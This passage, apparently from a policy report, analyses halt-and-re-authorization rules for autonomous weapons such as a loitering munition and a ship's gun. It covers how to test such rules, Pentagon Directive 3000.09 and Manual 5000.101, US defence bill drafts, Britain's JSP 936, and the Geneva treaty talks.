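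Live trials need an inert warhead and an independent safety system that can take control if the munition heads for the edge of the range. That system could hide a failure by intervening before the munition's own monitor does, so testers should count any intervention as a failure until they know why it was needed. CNAS also suggests adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, which would make it easier to fly trials that are likely to destroy the aircraft.

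The operators should be ordinary crews working a normal shift, who don't know when a problem will come. Bad requests should be as rare as they are in the field, or the test will overstate how well the operators perform. If 1.9 percent of requests are bad, as in the earlier example, a test with 200 bad requests would need about 10,500 requests in total. At 108 seconds each, these would take about 316 hours, which an army could cover by assigning 40 operators for one eight-hour day.

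### Plotting the permission state

Testers could also record what the munition was allowed to do at each moment, as well as what it did. In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli proposes plotting this "permission envelope" during simulated attacks on the weapon's sensors and links. He thinks Pentagon procedures already call for the kinds of test needed but don't yet include permission over time as a standard measurement.

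The plot could have time along the bottom and a horizontal band for each action (moving, sensing, transmitting, nominating a target, attacking). Each band is filled in while the software may carry out that action, and marks along the top show when the testers started and stopped each disturbance. This invented trial follows the band for attacking:

| Second | Event | Correct permission to attack | Recorded permission |
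|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal flight | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | False satellite signals push the position gap past 200 m | No | No |
| 50 | The false signals pause for one second | No | Yes, for one second |
| 95 | The gap has stayed below 100 m for 30 seconds, but nobody has approved | No | No |
| 100 | The operator approves | Yes | Yes |
| 110 | Testers load a different recognition model | No | Yes |

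The munition failed twice. It regained permission after a brief clean signal at 50 seconds, and at 110 seconds it kept an approval that the new model should have cancelled. No tank came into view during the trial, so the munition attacked nothing, and a test that recorded only attacks would have missed both failures.

Testers can use many such plots to measure how long each halt takes, how often permission returns too early, and which jamming pulses make permission switch on and off. They should take the record from the component that blocks the attack command, because an operator's display might show "halted" while the munition could still attack. The guidebook also recommends recording the system's internal data, which can help distinguish a coding error from a faulty sensor or too little training data.

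### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which evaluates AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions, and for live-fire testing of how well they survive and how lethal they are. Several of its requirements would apply directly to a halt rule:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.
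- They must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.
- They must combine live systems with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely.
- Live-fire tests must include attempts to corrupt the system's data and deceive its models.
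- Testers must support monitoring after fielding, such as automatic alerts or disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual doesn't require a human to re-authorize a weapon after it disengages. It also sets no maximum rate of missed halts, so each program would have to choose its own. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until the Pentagon has better ways of testing them. Its procedures would therefore not fully cover a munition that learned to fly or choose targets by trial and error.

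### The Pentagon's capacity to oversee the tests

The armed services' own agencies carry out operational tests. A central Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the most important programs and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office, saying they would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year.

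The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the number of posts to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 45 posts in January 2026, though later coverage often gives only the figure of 30. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

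Remaining staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise, and an overseer without that background would find it hard to judge whether the jamming tests for a halt rule were realistic. The office also lost access to its central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

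Some weapons may avoid this oversight. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing GAO, wrote in a letter that only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's "middle tier" fast track were on the oversight list in February 2026. If an army bought the loitering munition through that track, the central office might never examine its halt tests. Outsiders would also struggle to check them, because Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website.

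GAO's evidence about the added risk comes mainly from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. GAO's published findings include no example of a weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. The loss of data access and the shorter oversight list are better documented.

### Pass marks for the loitering munition

The pass marks below are assumptions, and the last column gives 95 percent upper bounds for independent trials.

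| Requirement | Trials | Pass mark | Bound if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts for time, position, link and equipment faults | 3,000 simulated and 60 live | No misses | 0.1% simulated, 5% live |
| Halts when a person is near the target | 300 scenes chosen by outsiders | At most 8 misses | 5% missed |
| Few needless halts | 300 normal engagements | At most 8 halts | 5% halted |
| Safe waiting | 300 halts, some with a failed computer or navigation | Never leaves the box or misses a battery deadline | 1% unsafe |
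| Considered answers | 200 bad requests among about 10,500 | At most 12 approved | 10% approved |
| Correct permission | Every trial | Never returns early or without approval | Depends on the number of trials |

The operators should also fail if they refuse more than, say, a tenth of the proper requests.

Even at these marks, the munition's errors and the operators' errors add up. If the munition fails to detect people near its target in 5 percent of the cases where they are present, and operators wrongly approve 10 percent of the attacks it does halt, it will still attack in 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14.5 percent of the cases in which it should not. Whether a commander can accept this depends on how often people are near the tanks. In a desert where that happens in 1 engagement in 1,000, the munition would make about one such attack in 7,000 engagements. In a town where it happens in 1 in 5, it would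 make one in about 34.

A munition that fails its tests for use in towns could still qualify for use in the desert. The Department of Defense guidebook supports this kind of limited certification, in which a system qualifies first for particular tasks and then for others as the evidence improves.

The ship's gun needs a much stricter limit on needless halts, because a single one could let a missile sink the ship. Testers would need to run about 3,000 missile engagements, nearly all simulated, without a needless halt to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

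### When a software update requires a repeat

A test result may no longer hold after an update, even if the developers meant to change very little. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn that small changes to a model's data or training can alter its behaviour significantly, and that testing can take longer than building the next version. The Department of Defense manual requires each program to define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, but lets the program choose the triggers.

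When the munition is changed, the repeated trials should cover everything the change could affect. A retrained recognition model needs new trials for people near the target, unfamiliar scenes and needless halts. It also needs new operator trials if its errors look different on the screen. If a trigger's threshold changes, that trigger needs new trials for both missed and needless halts. A new camera requires repeating all the trials. The boundary monitor's earlier results can still be used if it runs separate, unchanged code on its own hardware.

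A move to a new region, or new enemy camouflage, should also trigger a repeat, even though the software is the same.

Much of the testing can be quick. A hundred computers could run 3,000 simulated half-hour flights in 15 hours. Testers could also run the old and new versions on the same scenes and examine every case where their outputs differ, though this would not reveal mistakes that both versions make. Live flights and operator trials take longer, so an army in a hurry could field the update before completing them and require human approval for every target.

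Test scenes become less useful once developers learn which ones the munition failed, because they can then fix those cases without fixing the general weakness. The outside team therefore has to keep adding new scenes.

Testing should continue after fielding, because the rarest failures may never appear in a trial. The munition's records will show how often it halts needlessly, but they won't identify the times it should have halted and didn't. To find those failures, investigators would have to review a random sample of the attacks that went ahead without a halt.

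## How DoD Directive 3000.09 reviews such a rule

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons, and the results of tests like those above would be part of the evidence they consider. The directive also contains a clause that resembles a halt and re-authorization rule. If a weapon can't keep an engagement within its limits, it must either end the engagement or get more input from its operator. A weapon can therefore comply by ending every such engagement, without any operator input.

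### Which version applies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also calls for a review of the directive every year. A copy of *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still showed the version of 25 January 2023 when it was saved on 13 August 2026. As of 6 December 2026 there was no sign of a published update, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to the public. Officials may have finished a new version without releasing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

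Any update has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which only partly favours a halt rule. The memorandum calls for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. But it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and it defines robustness as maintaining performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. A halt rule would stop a weapon from attacking in those conditions. A munition that stopped attacking but kept tracking tanks might follow the rule and still count as robust, if officials treated tracking as performance.

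The memorandum also directs the department to make sure no company can disable AI systems that troops depend on. That would rule out a fleet-wide stop that the manufacturer could order alone, but it wouldn't affect a halt under the commander's control.

### What the clause requires

Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, weapons should complete engagements as commanders and operators intend, within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

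| Question | Halt and re-authorization rule | Directive's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the attack? | A trigger that someone stated beforehand | The weapon's inability to keep within its constraints |
| Must the weapon ask a person? | Yes, before it may attack again | No, it may end the engagement instead |
| What must stop? | Every attack that the trigger covers | The engagement in question |
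| Who answers? | Someone senior enough for that trigger | An "operator", of no stated rank |
| How quickly? | Within the time budget | No limit stated |
| What if nobody answers? | The halt stands | The weapon may not continue that engagement |

The third row could matter a great deal because the directive's glossary doesn't define "engagement". If it means an attack on one target, the loitering munition could break off its dive at one tank, start a new engagement with the next, and comply with the clause both times. Under a halt rule, if a fault affected every target, the munition would lose permission to attack any of them until a person restored it.

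The clause is also vague about the operator's role. The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" but doesn't explain what counts as "input". Input could be a considered decision based on new images or a single press of a button.

The clause does not define an anomaly either. Suppose the munition finds a tank beside a funeral procession ten minutes into its flight, well inside its 5 km box. On a narrow reading, the clause does not apply, because the munition can still finish the attack on time and in the right place. On a broader reading, it does apply, because the commander never intended an attack near a funeral and that intention is one of the "operational constraints".

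A commander can remove the doubt by writing "nobody within 50 metres of the target" into the order. The clause would then cover that condition, as it would any other trigger the commander stated as a constraint. But it doesn't require the commander to state any particular trigger.

### The clause applied to the two weapons

The clause clearly applies to the munition's halt at minute 12, because the munition's two position estimates disagree and it can't confirm that it is inside the permitted area. It could satisfy the directive either by requesting operator input or by flying to its disposal area and crashing, although crashing destroys a munition that may have had nothing wrong with it.

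The ship's gun is a harder case. If a radar return matches no known missile but the object is within the area and time frame set for the engagement, the gun can still complete the engagement within its constraints, and the clause may not require it to stop. A friendly identification signal is different, because the crew plainly doesn't intend to shoot down its own side's aircraft.

The clause could also limit a commander's ability to approve firing in advance. The emergency order described earlier lets the gun fire after a halt if the object is fast and heading straight for the ship. Since the clause calls for "additional" input before the gun continues, an order given the previous evening may not count as that input. The commander could avoid the problem by wording the order so that an unfamiliar radar return does not breach the gun's constraints. The gun would behave the same way under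 either wording, so in this case the clause constrains how the commander drafts the order more than what the gun does.

### What counts as a failure

The directive also requires weapons to be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and this requirement could support a halt rule too. The glossary defines failure broadly as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It lists possible causes including software errors, jamming, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The funeral procession would count as an unanticipated situation even if it breached no constraint.

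The same definition limits how much caution the directive requires. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and "does not mean achieving the ...". An attack on the correct target can still count as an unintended engagement if it does more harm to bystanders than the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows.

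Suppose the munition would make 10,000 attacks without any triggers, and that ten of them would be wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Setting | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Proper attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No triggers | 10 | 9,990 |
| Loose triggers | 3 | 9,890 |
| Strict triggers | 1 | 8,990 |
| Never attack | 0 | 0 |

Under the definition, a program need not choose the last row, but the definition doesn't help it choose among the other three because the directive gives no number for "acceptable". The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

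The table assumes that every halt ends the attack. With re-authorization, an operator could approve most of the 1,000 proper attacks that the strict triggers had stopped, often after only a few minutes. That gives a program a practical reason to ask a person instead of aborting, even though the clause allows either.

### Senior review

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports these officials and can advise a program on whether it needs a review.

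| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The design ends the engagement or obtains operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
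| Failures | The design addresses and minimizes them | Safety and security measures are in place, with a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Suitable plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Displays are understandable, and training covers the weapon's limitations |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

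For weapons that use AI, officials also check plans, and later the weapon's use, against the Pentagon's AI principles.

Officials therefore check the clause explicitly while the munition is still a design. The list for the second review doesn't repeat the clause, though the directive's general policy still requires testing to provide confidence that the weapon complies. A program that had built a halt rule would do well to present its test results at the second review, including how often operators approved bad requests. A munition that met the pass marks suggested earlier could still carry out 14.5 percent of the attacks it should not make. Officials would have to decide whether that rate was acceptable where the army meant to use the munition.

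Engineers could settle much of the munition's design, including whether it can ask an operator for help, before any senior official examined it. The first review comes before formal development. For major programs, that stage begins at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process, and for others it begins after a preliminary design review. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Horowitz also co-authored the automation-bias experiments described above.

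The second review is harder to avoid because "fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, however the military bought it. The definition expressly includes the middle-tier fast track. A munition bought that way might escape the central test office's oversight, but it would still need senior approval before troops could use it in combat.

### Monitoring and repeat reviews

The monitoring regime has to identify and address changes that could contribute to failures, whether in the operating environment, the data a weapon receives or the way troops use it. People could do this by studying records from many flights, so the directive doesn't require each weapon to carry a monitor that can stop an attack. Analysts might notice, for example, that the munition's position trigger had started to fire five times as often in one valley, and look for a jammer there.

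Some programs may not be ready to do this. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not reviews under the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the memo's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

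A modified weapon needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if it differs substantially from the approved version and so falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive lists five kinds of change that can have this effect, and the munition could undergo all of them:

- algorithms: engineers replace the recognition model
- missions: commanders use it to defend a convoy instead of searching a box
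- environments: the army takes it from the desert to a town
- targets: the army adds supply trucks to the list
- expected countermeasures: the enemy starts covering tanks with tyres

The directive doesn't explain how large a difference has to be to count as substantial, so much depends on how broadly the officials worded the first approval. A move to a town clearly falls outside an approval for attacks on armoured vehicles "in open desert", but may not fall outside one for attacks "in all terrain". The wording also matters for the halt rule. An engineer might later let the munition lift its own halts once its position estimates agreed, and call this a minor software change. Officials could prevent that by recording in the approval that only a person may restore permission to attack.

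The testing requirements offer some further protection. They refer to a weapon's "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move from one operating state to another. The munition's matrix would include the move from "halted" to "cleared to attack". If a software update allowed that move without a person, the matrix would change. The directive says such a change "may" require new operational tests of the whole weapon, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order.

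### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles, aircraft or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with only materiel as targets
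4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against materiel

The clause applies to all of these weapons because it is part of the general policy for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The exemptions apply only to the paragraph on senior approval.

| Weapon and use | Senior review | Clause on ending or asking |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that selects its own tanks | Before development and before fielding | Applies |
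| Version of it that attacks only what an operator selects | Exempt | Applies |
| Supervised ship's gun firing at missiles | Exempt | Applies |
| The same gun selecting people in small boats | Before development and before fielding | Applies |
| Loitering munition with an urgent-need waiver | Waived | Applies |

Halting and asking for approval would not exempt the munition from review, because it selects its own targets until an anomaly triggers the halt. Constant supervision would not exempt it either, because it searches for tanks to attack instead of defending a ship or base. If the maker sold a semi-autonomous version with the autonomous software installed but switched off, its status would depend on what the military intended. Commanders could not switch the software on for an attack without specific approval in that case.

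The gun is exempt only if a sailor can stop it before unacceptable damage occurs, as the definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires. On the original ship, an object flying at 900 metres a second would leave about eight seconds between detection and the first useful shot, and the sailor needs about 14 seconds to respond. If the object is a friendly jet, the sailor will probably be too late to stop the gun. The directive sets no minimum time, so a program could argue that a working stop button is enough. A stricter reader could answer that the definition isn't met if the operator can't press the button in time.

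Even with an exemption, the gun must pass realistic tests and go through the military's ordinary approval process. Under the directive, the Pentagon's purchasing rules should also make programs document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the three senior officials never have to check how the gun handles a halt.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for the waiver. The policy's requirements still apply when the review is waived. A munition fielded under a waiver would therefore still have to end an engagement or consult its operator if it could not stay within its limits, but no senior official would have verified that it was able to do so.

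### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Horowitz described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Several of the changes are significant for a halt rule.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
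|---|---|---|
| Strength of the assurance | Testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons comply | They "will provide sufficient confidence" |
| Limits in the clause | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| Operator's input | The weapon must "seek" it | The weapon must "obtain" it |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
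| Exempt defences | Crewed ships, vehicles, aircraft and bases | Also networked defences and uncrewed vehicles |
| Modified weapons | No separate rule on repeat review | New review after substantial changes |
| Monitoring | Not on the reviewers' list | On the list for fielding |
| Waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception |

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" seems to weaken the requirement and gives officials more discretion. The new phrase is also more accurate, because no amount of testing could ensure that the munition always halts. However, neither the clause nor the list of checks sets a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence, which is a weakness.

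The 2023 version of the clause is stronger because it covers more kinds of limits. The Department of Defense's 2012 text applied only when a weapon couldn't finish an engagement in time. A munition that strayed out of its 5 km box with ten minutes left in its time limit would trigger the 2023 clause but not the 2012 one.

Replacing "seek" with "obtain" also means that silence can't count as permission where the clause applies. Under "seek", a weapon that requested input, received no reply and attacked anyway would arguably have complied.

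The lost-communications rule was close to what Scharre calls a fail-safe design. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had a degraded or lost link, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Dropping the rule did limited damage, because the 2012 rule was a condition for avoiding senior review, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that broke it. A drone that starts to choose its own targets when an enemy jams its link would also need their approval under the 2023 text, because it has an autonomous mode. But designers lost an explicit instruction about what a semi-autonomous weapon should do without its link. The clause is a poor substitute, because a jammed drone may still be able to finish its attack on time and inside its area.

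Officials can now waive their own check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. But the waiver doesn't cover a separate paragraph that makes the armed services responsible for ensuring that the legal review takes place.

### Criticism and defence of the directive

Some critics think the directive covers too little. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, as a drone does. The 2023 text excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so separate software that sent an artillery battery the wrong coordinates might not have to meet the clause. Just Security's article also calls for updated definitions, though not for an overhaul.

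Other objections come from people who want the military to move faster. In a January 2026 speech about military AI in general, quoted by NPR, Hegseth called military "committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The same complaint could easily be made about a process that requires two senior reviews, and two more after each substantial change, especially when troops want new software within hours. The waiver partly answers this complaint by letting the military field a weapon before the reviews in an emergency.

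The best argument for the directive's loose wording is that it has to cover very different weapons. The munition's operator may have 15 minutes to answer, while the sailor may have nine seconds. A fixed response time that suited one would be useless for the other, and requiring a senior approver would leave the ship undefended. The directive instead requires officials to examine each weapon's design and planned use. Because it bans no particular weapon, a program with good evidence can be approved.

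This defence is convincing on response times but much less convincing on the choice between ending an engagement and asking a person whether to continue. Requiring a person's approval before the munition attacked again would have little downside, and the directive could require it only for weapons that can wait. It already makes a similar distinction by exempting local defences from senior review.

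The directive is also easy to change. It is the department's own policy, and the president ordered its revision in a single paragraph. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. A later version of the directive could weaken or remove the clause unless Congress writes it into law.

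### What the public knows about actual reviews

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 version as evidence of a commitment to being "a transparent global leader" in responsible policy on military AI. The directive is public, but officials have been much less open about how they apply it. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), they repeatedly declined that year to discuss which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed.

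Without that information, outsiders can't tell how reviewers interpret the clause. Reviewers may accept a munition that destroys itself whenever it meets a problem, or require it to contact an operator first. They may read "operational constraints" to include people near the target, or only the limits in the commander's order. Officials could publish their general answers to these questions, with invented examples if necessary, without revealing which weapons they had reviewed or what would make a particular weapon halt.

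## What Congress, other governments and treaty drafts would require

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a lasting rule would have to come from Congress or a treaty. Most of the texts under discussion call for human judgment, control or responsibility. A commander could satisfy nearly all of these texts before launch, because they don't require a new human decision after conditions change.

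The law of war already contains something close to a halt rule. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which binds most states but not the United States or Türkiye, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But this duty depends on someone noticing the problem, so it may never take effect if a loitering munition finds a tank beside a funeral procession and nobody is watching. A halt rule would fill that gap by stopping the attack and sending the images to a person.

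### The US defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own about a week later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the leaders of both committees in October with its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). There was no sign of a final version by early December, so the wording below comes from the committee versions and may change.

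The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Its main provision calls for "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The Pentagon would also need procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" that force. An order naming the munition's commander and operator might be enough to comply. If the munition's position estimates then disagreed at minute 12, investigators would know whom to question afterwards, but the munition wouldn't need approval from either person to continue.

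The Senate text is much more detailed. Weapons must have a design that "enables commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They must also:

- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
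- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets

These measures help a person who has already noticed a problem, but none of them makes the weapon stop and request re-authorization. The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, would write the Pentagon's directive into law. They also think it would in effect override the president's June memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because a commander who launches a munition and accepts responsibility for whatever it hits arguably meets the standard of "ultimate human responsibility", even if no person sees a target. The amendment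 would, however, stop the Pentagon from dropping the standard on its own. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole, citing its cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

Two less noticed provisions of the Senate text would matter more for a halt rule. The first would codify the directive's senior review, in which officials check that a weapon is designed to end an engagement or get operator input when it can't stay within its limits. That design requirement might therefore gain some legal force indirectly, depending on how the final act describes the review. The second would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident inquiries rarely record the attacks that people stopped. If the Pentagon logged every justified refusal to re-authorize after a halt as a near miss, it could eventually estimate how many wrong attacks its operators prevent.

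### Whether to fix a minimum in law

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. Basumallik and colleagues explain that recent defence acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, annual reports on approved and deployed weapons through 2029, and written notice within 30 days of each urgent-need waiver. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues would also require notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

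Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and set a five-second minimum that would make a human decision before each attack the default. Full autonomy would be an exception for particular missions, and commanders could waive the minimum. The group argues that Congress should act soon, because weapon programs gain political supporters once they are funded, and armed forces come to depend on weapons they already have. It would also require makers of military AI to report known failure modes before winning a contract. Those reports would be a useful starting point for a list of events that trigger re-authorization.

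The proposal requires more human decisions than a halt rule does. But once a commander waived the five-second minimum for the munition's mission, the proposal would not require another human decision if conditions changed. Congress could fix this by letting commanders waive the minimum but not the triggers.

Opponents of a statutory rule also have the practical argument that numbers in a statute can become outdated quickly and are hard to change. Basumallik and colleagues therefore suggest that if Congress codifies the directive, it might keep the Pentagon's power to depart from parts of it, or make the law expire after one or two years. They also point out that the Senate text does not make clear whether the current waiver would survive.

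This is a good argument against putting five seconds, or a 50-metre distance from people, into law. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that silence never counts as approval, since better sensors or faster missiles wouldn't make that rule obsolete. An expiry date is also risky, because a divided Congress might let the law lapse without deciding to.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI across defence, in November 2024. The directive makes senior officers responsible for managing the risks of AI systems throughout their life cycles. But it governs projects, and a project can comply even if its weapon receives no human input in flight. Separate British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but a human decision to launch could meet that requirement.

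At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Britain supported a new legal review when a modification has a "material impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Retraining a munition's recognition model would probably qualify, but flying an unmodified munition over a town instead of a desert would not. The US directive, however, lists a new environment among the changes that can require another review.

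### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years on possible elements of an agreement. The group's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), comes closest of any of these documents to a re-authorization rule. Under this draft, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention".

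Under that wording, a munition would need a person's agreement to search an 8 km box instead of its assigned 5 km box. But in most cases where a halt would be useful, circumstances change while the munition's parameters stay as the commander set them. This is true of the funeral procession, the scattered formation and the truce.

The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. A large enough change during a flight could make continued use unlawful, but as with Article 57, somebody has to know about the change.

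The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgment and control. But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The clause on mission parameters seems to have survived in some form, since Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) that day. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. On that reading, the munition needs no further human decision inside its box until minute 30.

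At the same meeting, the chair more helpfully explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class still fits the text's description of an autonomous system. This partly answers the question about the scattered tanks, since drones that hunt for any tank fit the description but drones that attack the commander's formation may not. The statement doesn't require the drones to contact the commander when they switch from attacking the formation to hunting for any tank.

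When the convention's parties considered what to do with the report in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating new rules. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but any one party can block a decision under the consensus rule.

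### The Red Cross and the states that oppose a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with two limits that were missing from the expert group's draft report of July 2026. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Earlier Geneva drafts had included the second limit. The ICRC illustrates the need for it with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon cleared to attack the bus during that time could kill civilians after the bus returns to civilian use.

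These limits would reduce the need for halts, because a tank's status seldom changes during a flight. They would permit both the loitering munition and the ship's gun. They wouldn't account for civilians who walk up to a tank after launch, and the ICRC's proposed additions don't include a duty to seek human authorization again when that happens.

States that oppose a treaty, including Russia and the United States, argue that existing law is enough. Türkiye adds that references to human control should not imply constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A halt rule is compatible with Türkiye's position, since it requires human intervention only after a triggering event. The claim that existing law is enough is harder to accept, because that law prohibits certain attacks but doesn't specify how an unsupervised weapon should detect that an attack has become unlawful.

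### The texts compared

| Text | Trigger | Required action | Approver | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | It becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful | Cancel or suspend it | None named | Binds its parties |
| US directive, 2023 | The weapon can't stay within its limits | End the engagement or obtain operator input | An operator, if asked | Pentagon policy |
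| House committee bill | None | Identify the people responsible | None for a halt | Law only if enacted |
| Senate committee bill | None | Allow supervision and intervention | None for a halt | Law only if enacted |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Every attack, unless waived or excluded | Allow five seconds for a human decision | The operator | Proposal |
| JSP 936 | None during an attack | Manage the project's risks | Senior officers, for the project | British ministry policy |
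| Geneva draft, December 2025 | The weapon would significantly change its own mission | Human intervention | Any human | None |
| ICRC additions | None | Don't target people, and attack only objects military by nature | None | Proposal for a treaty |

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It supplies what most of the texts leave out.

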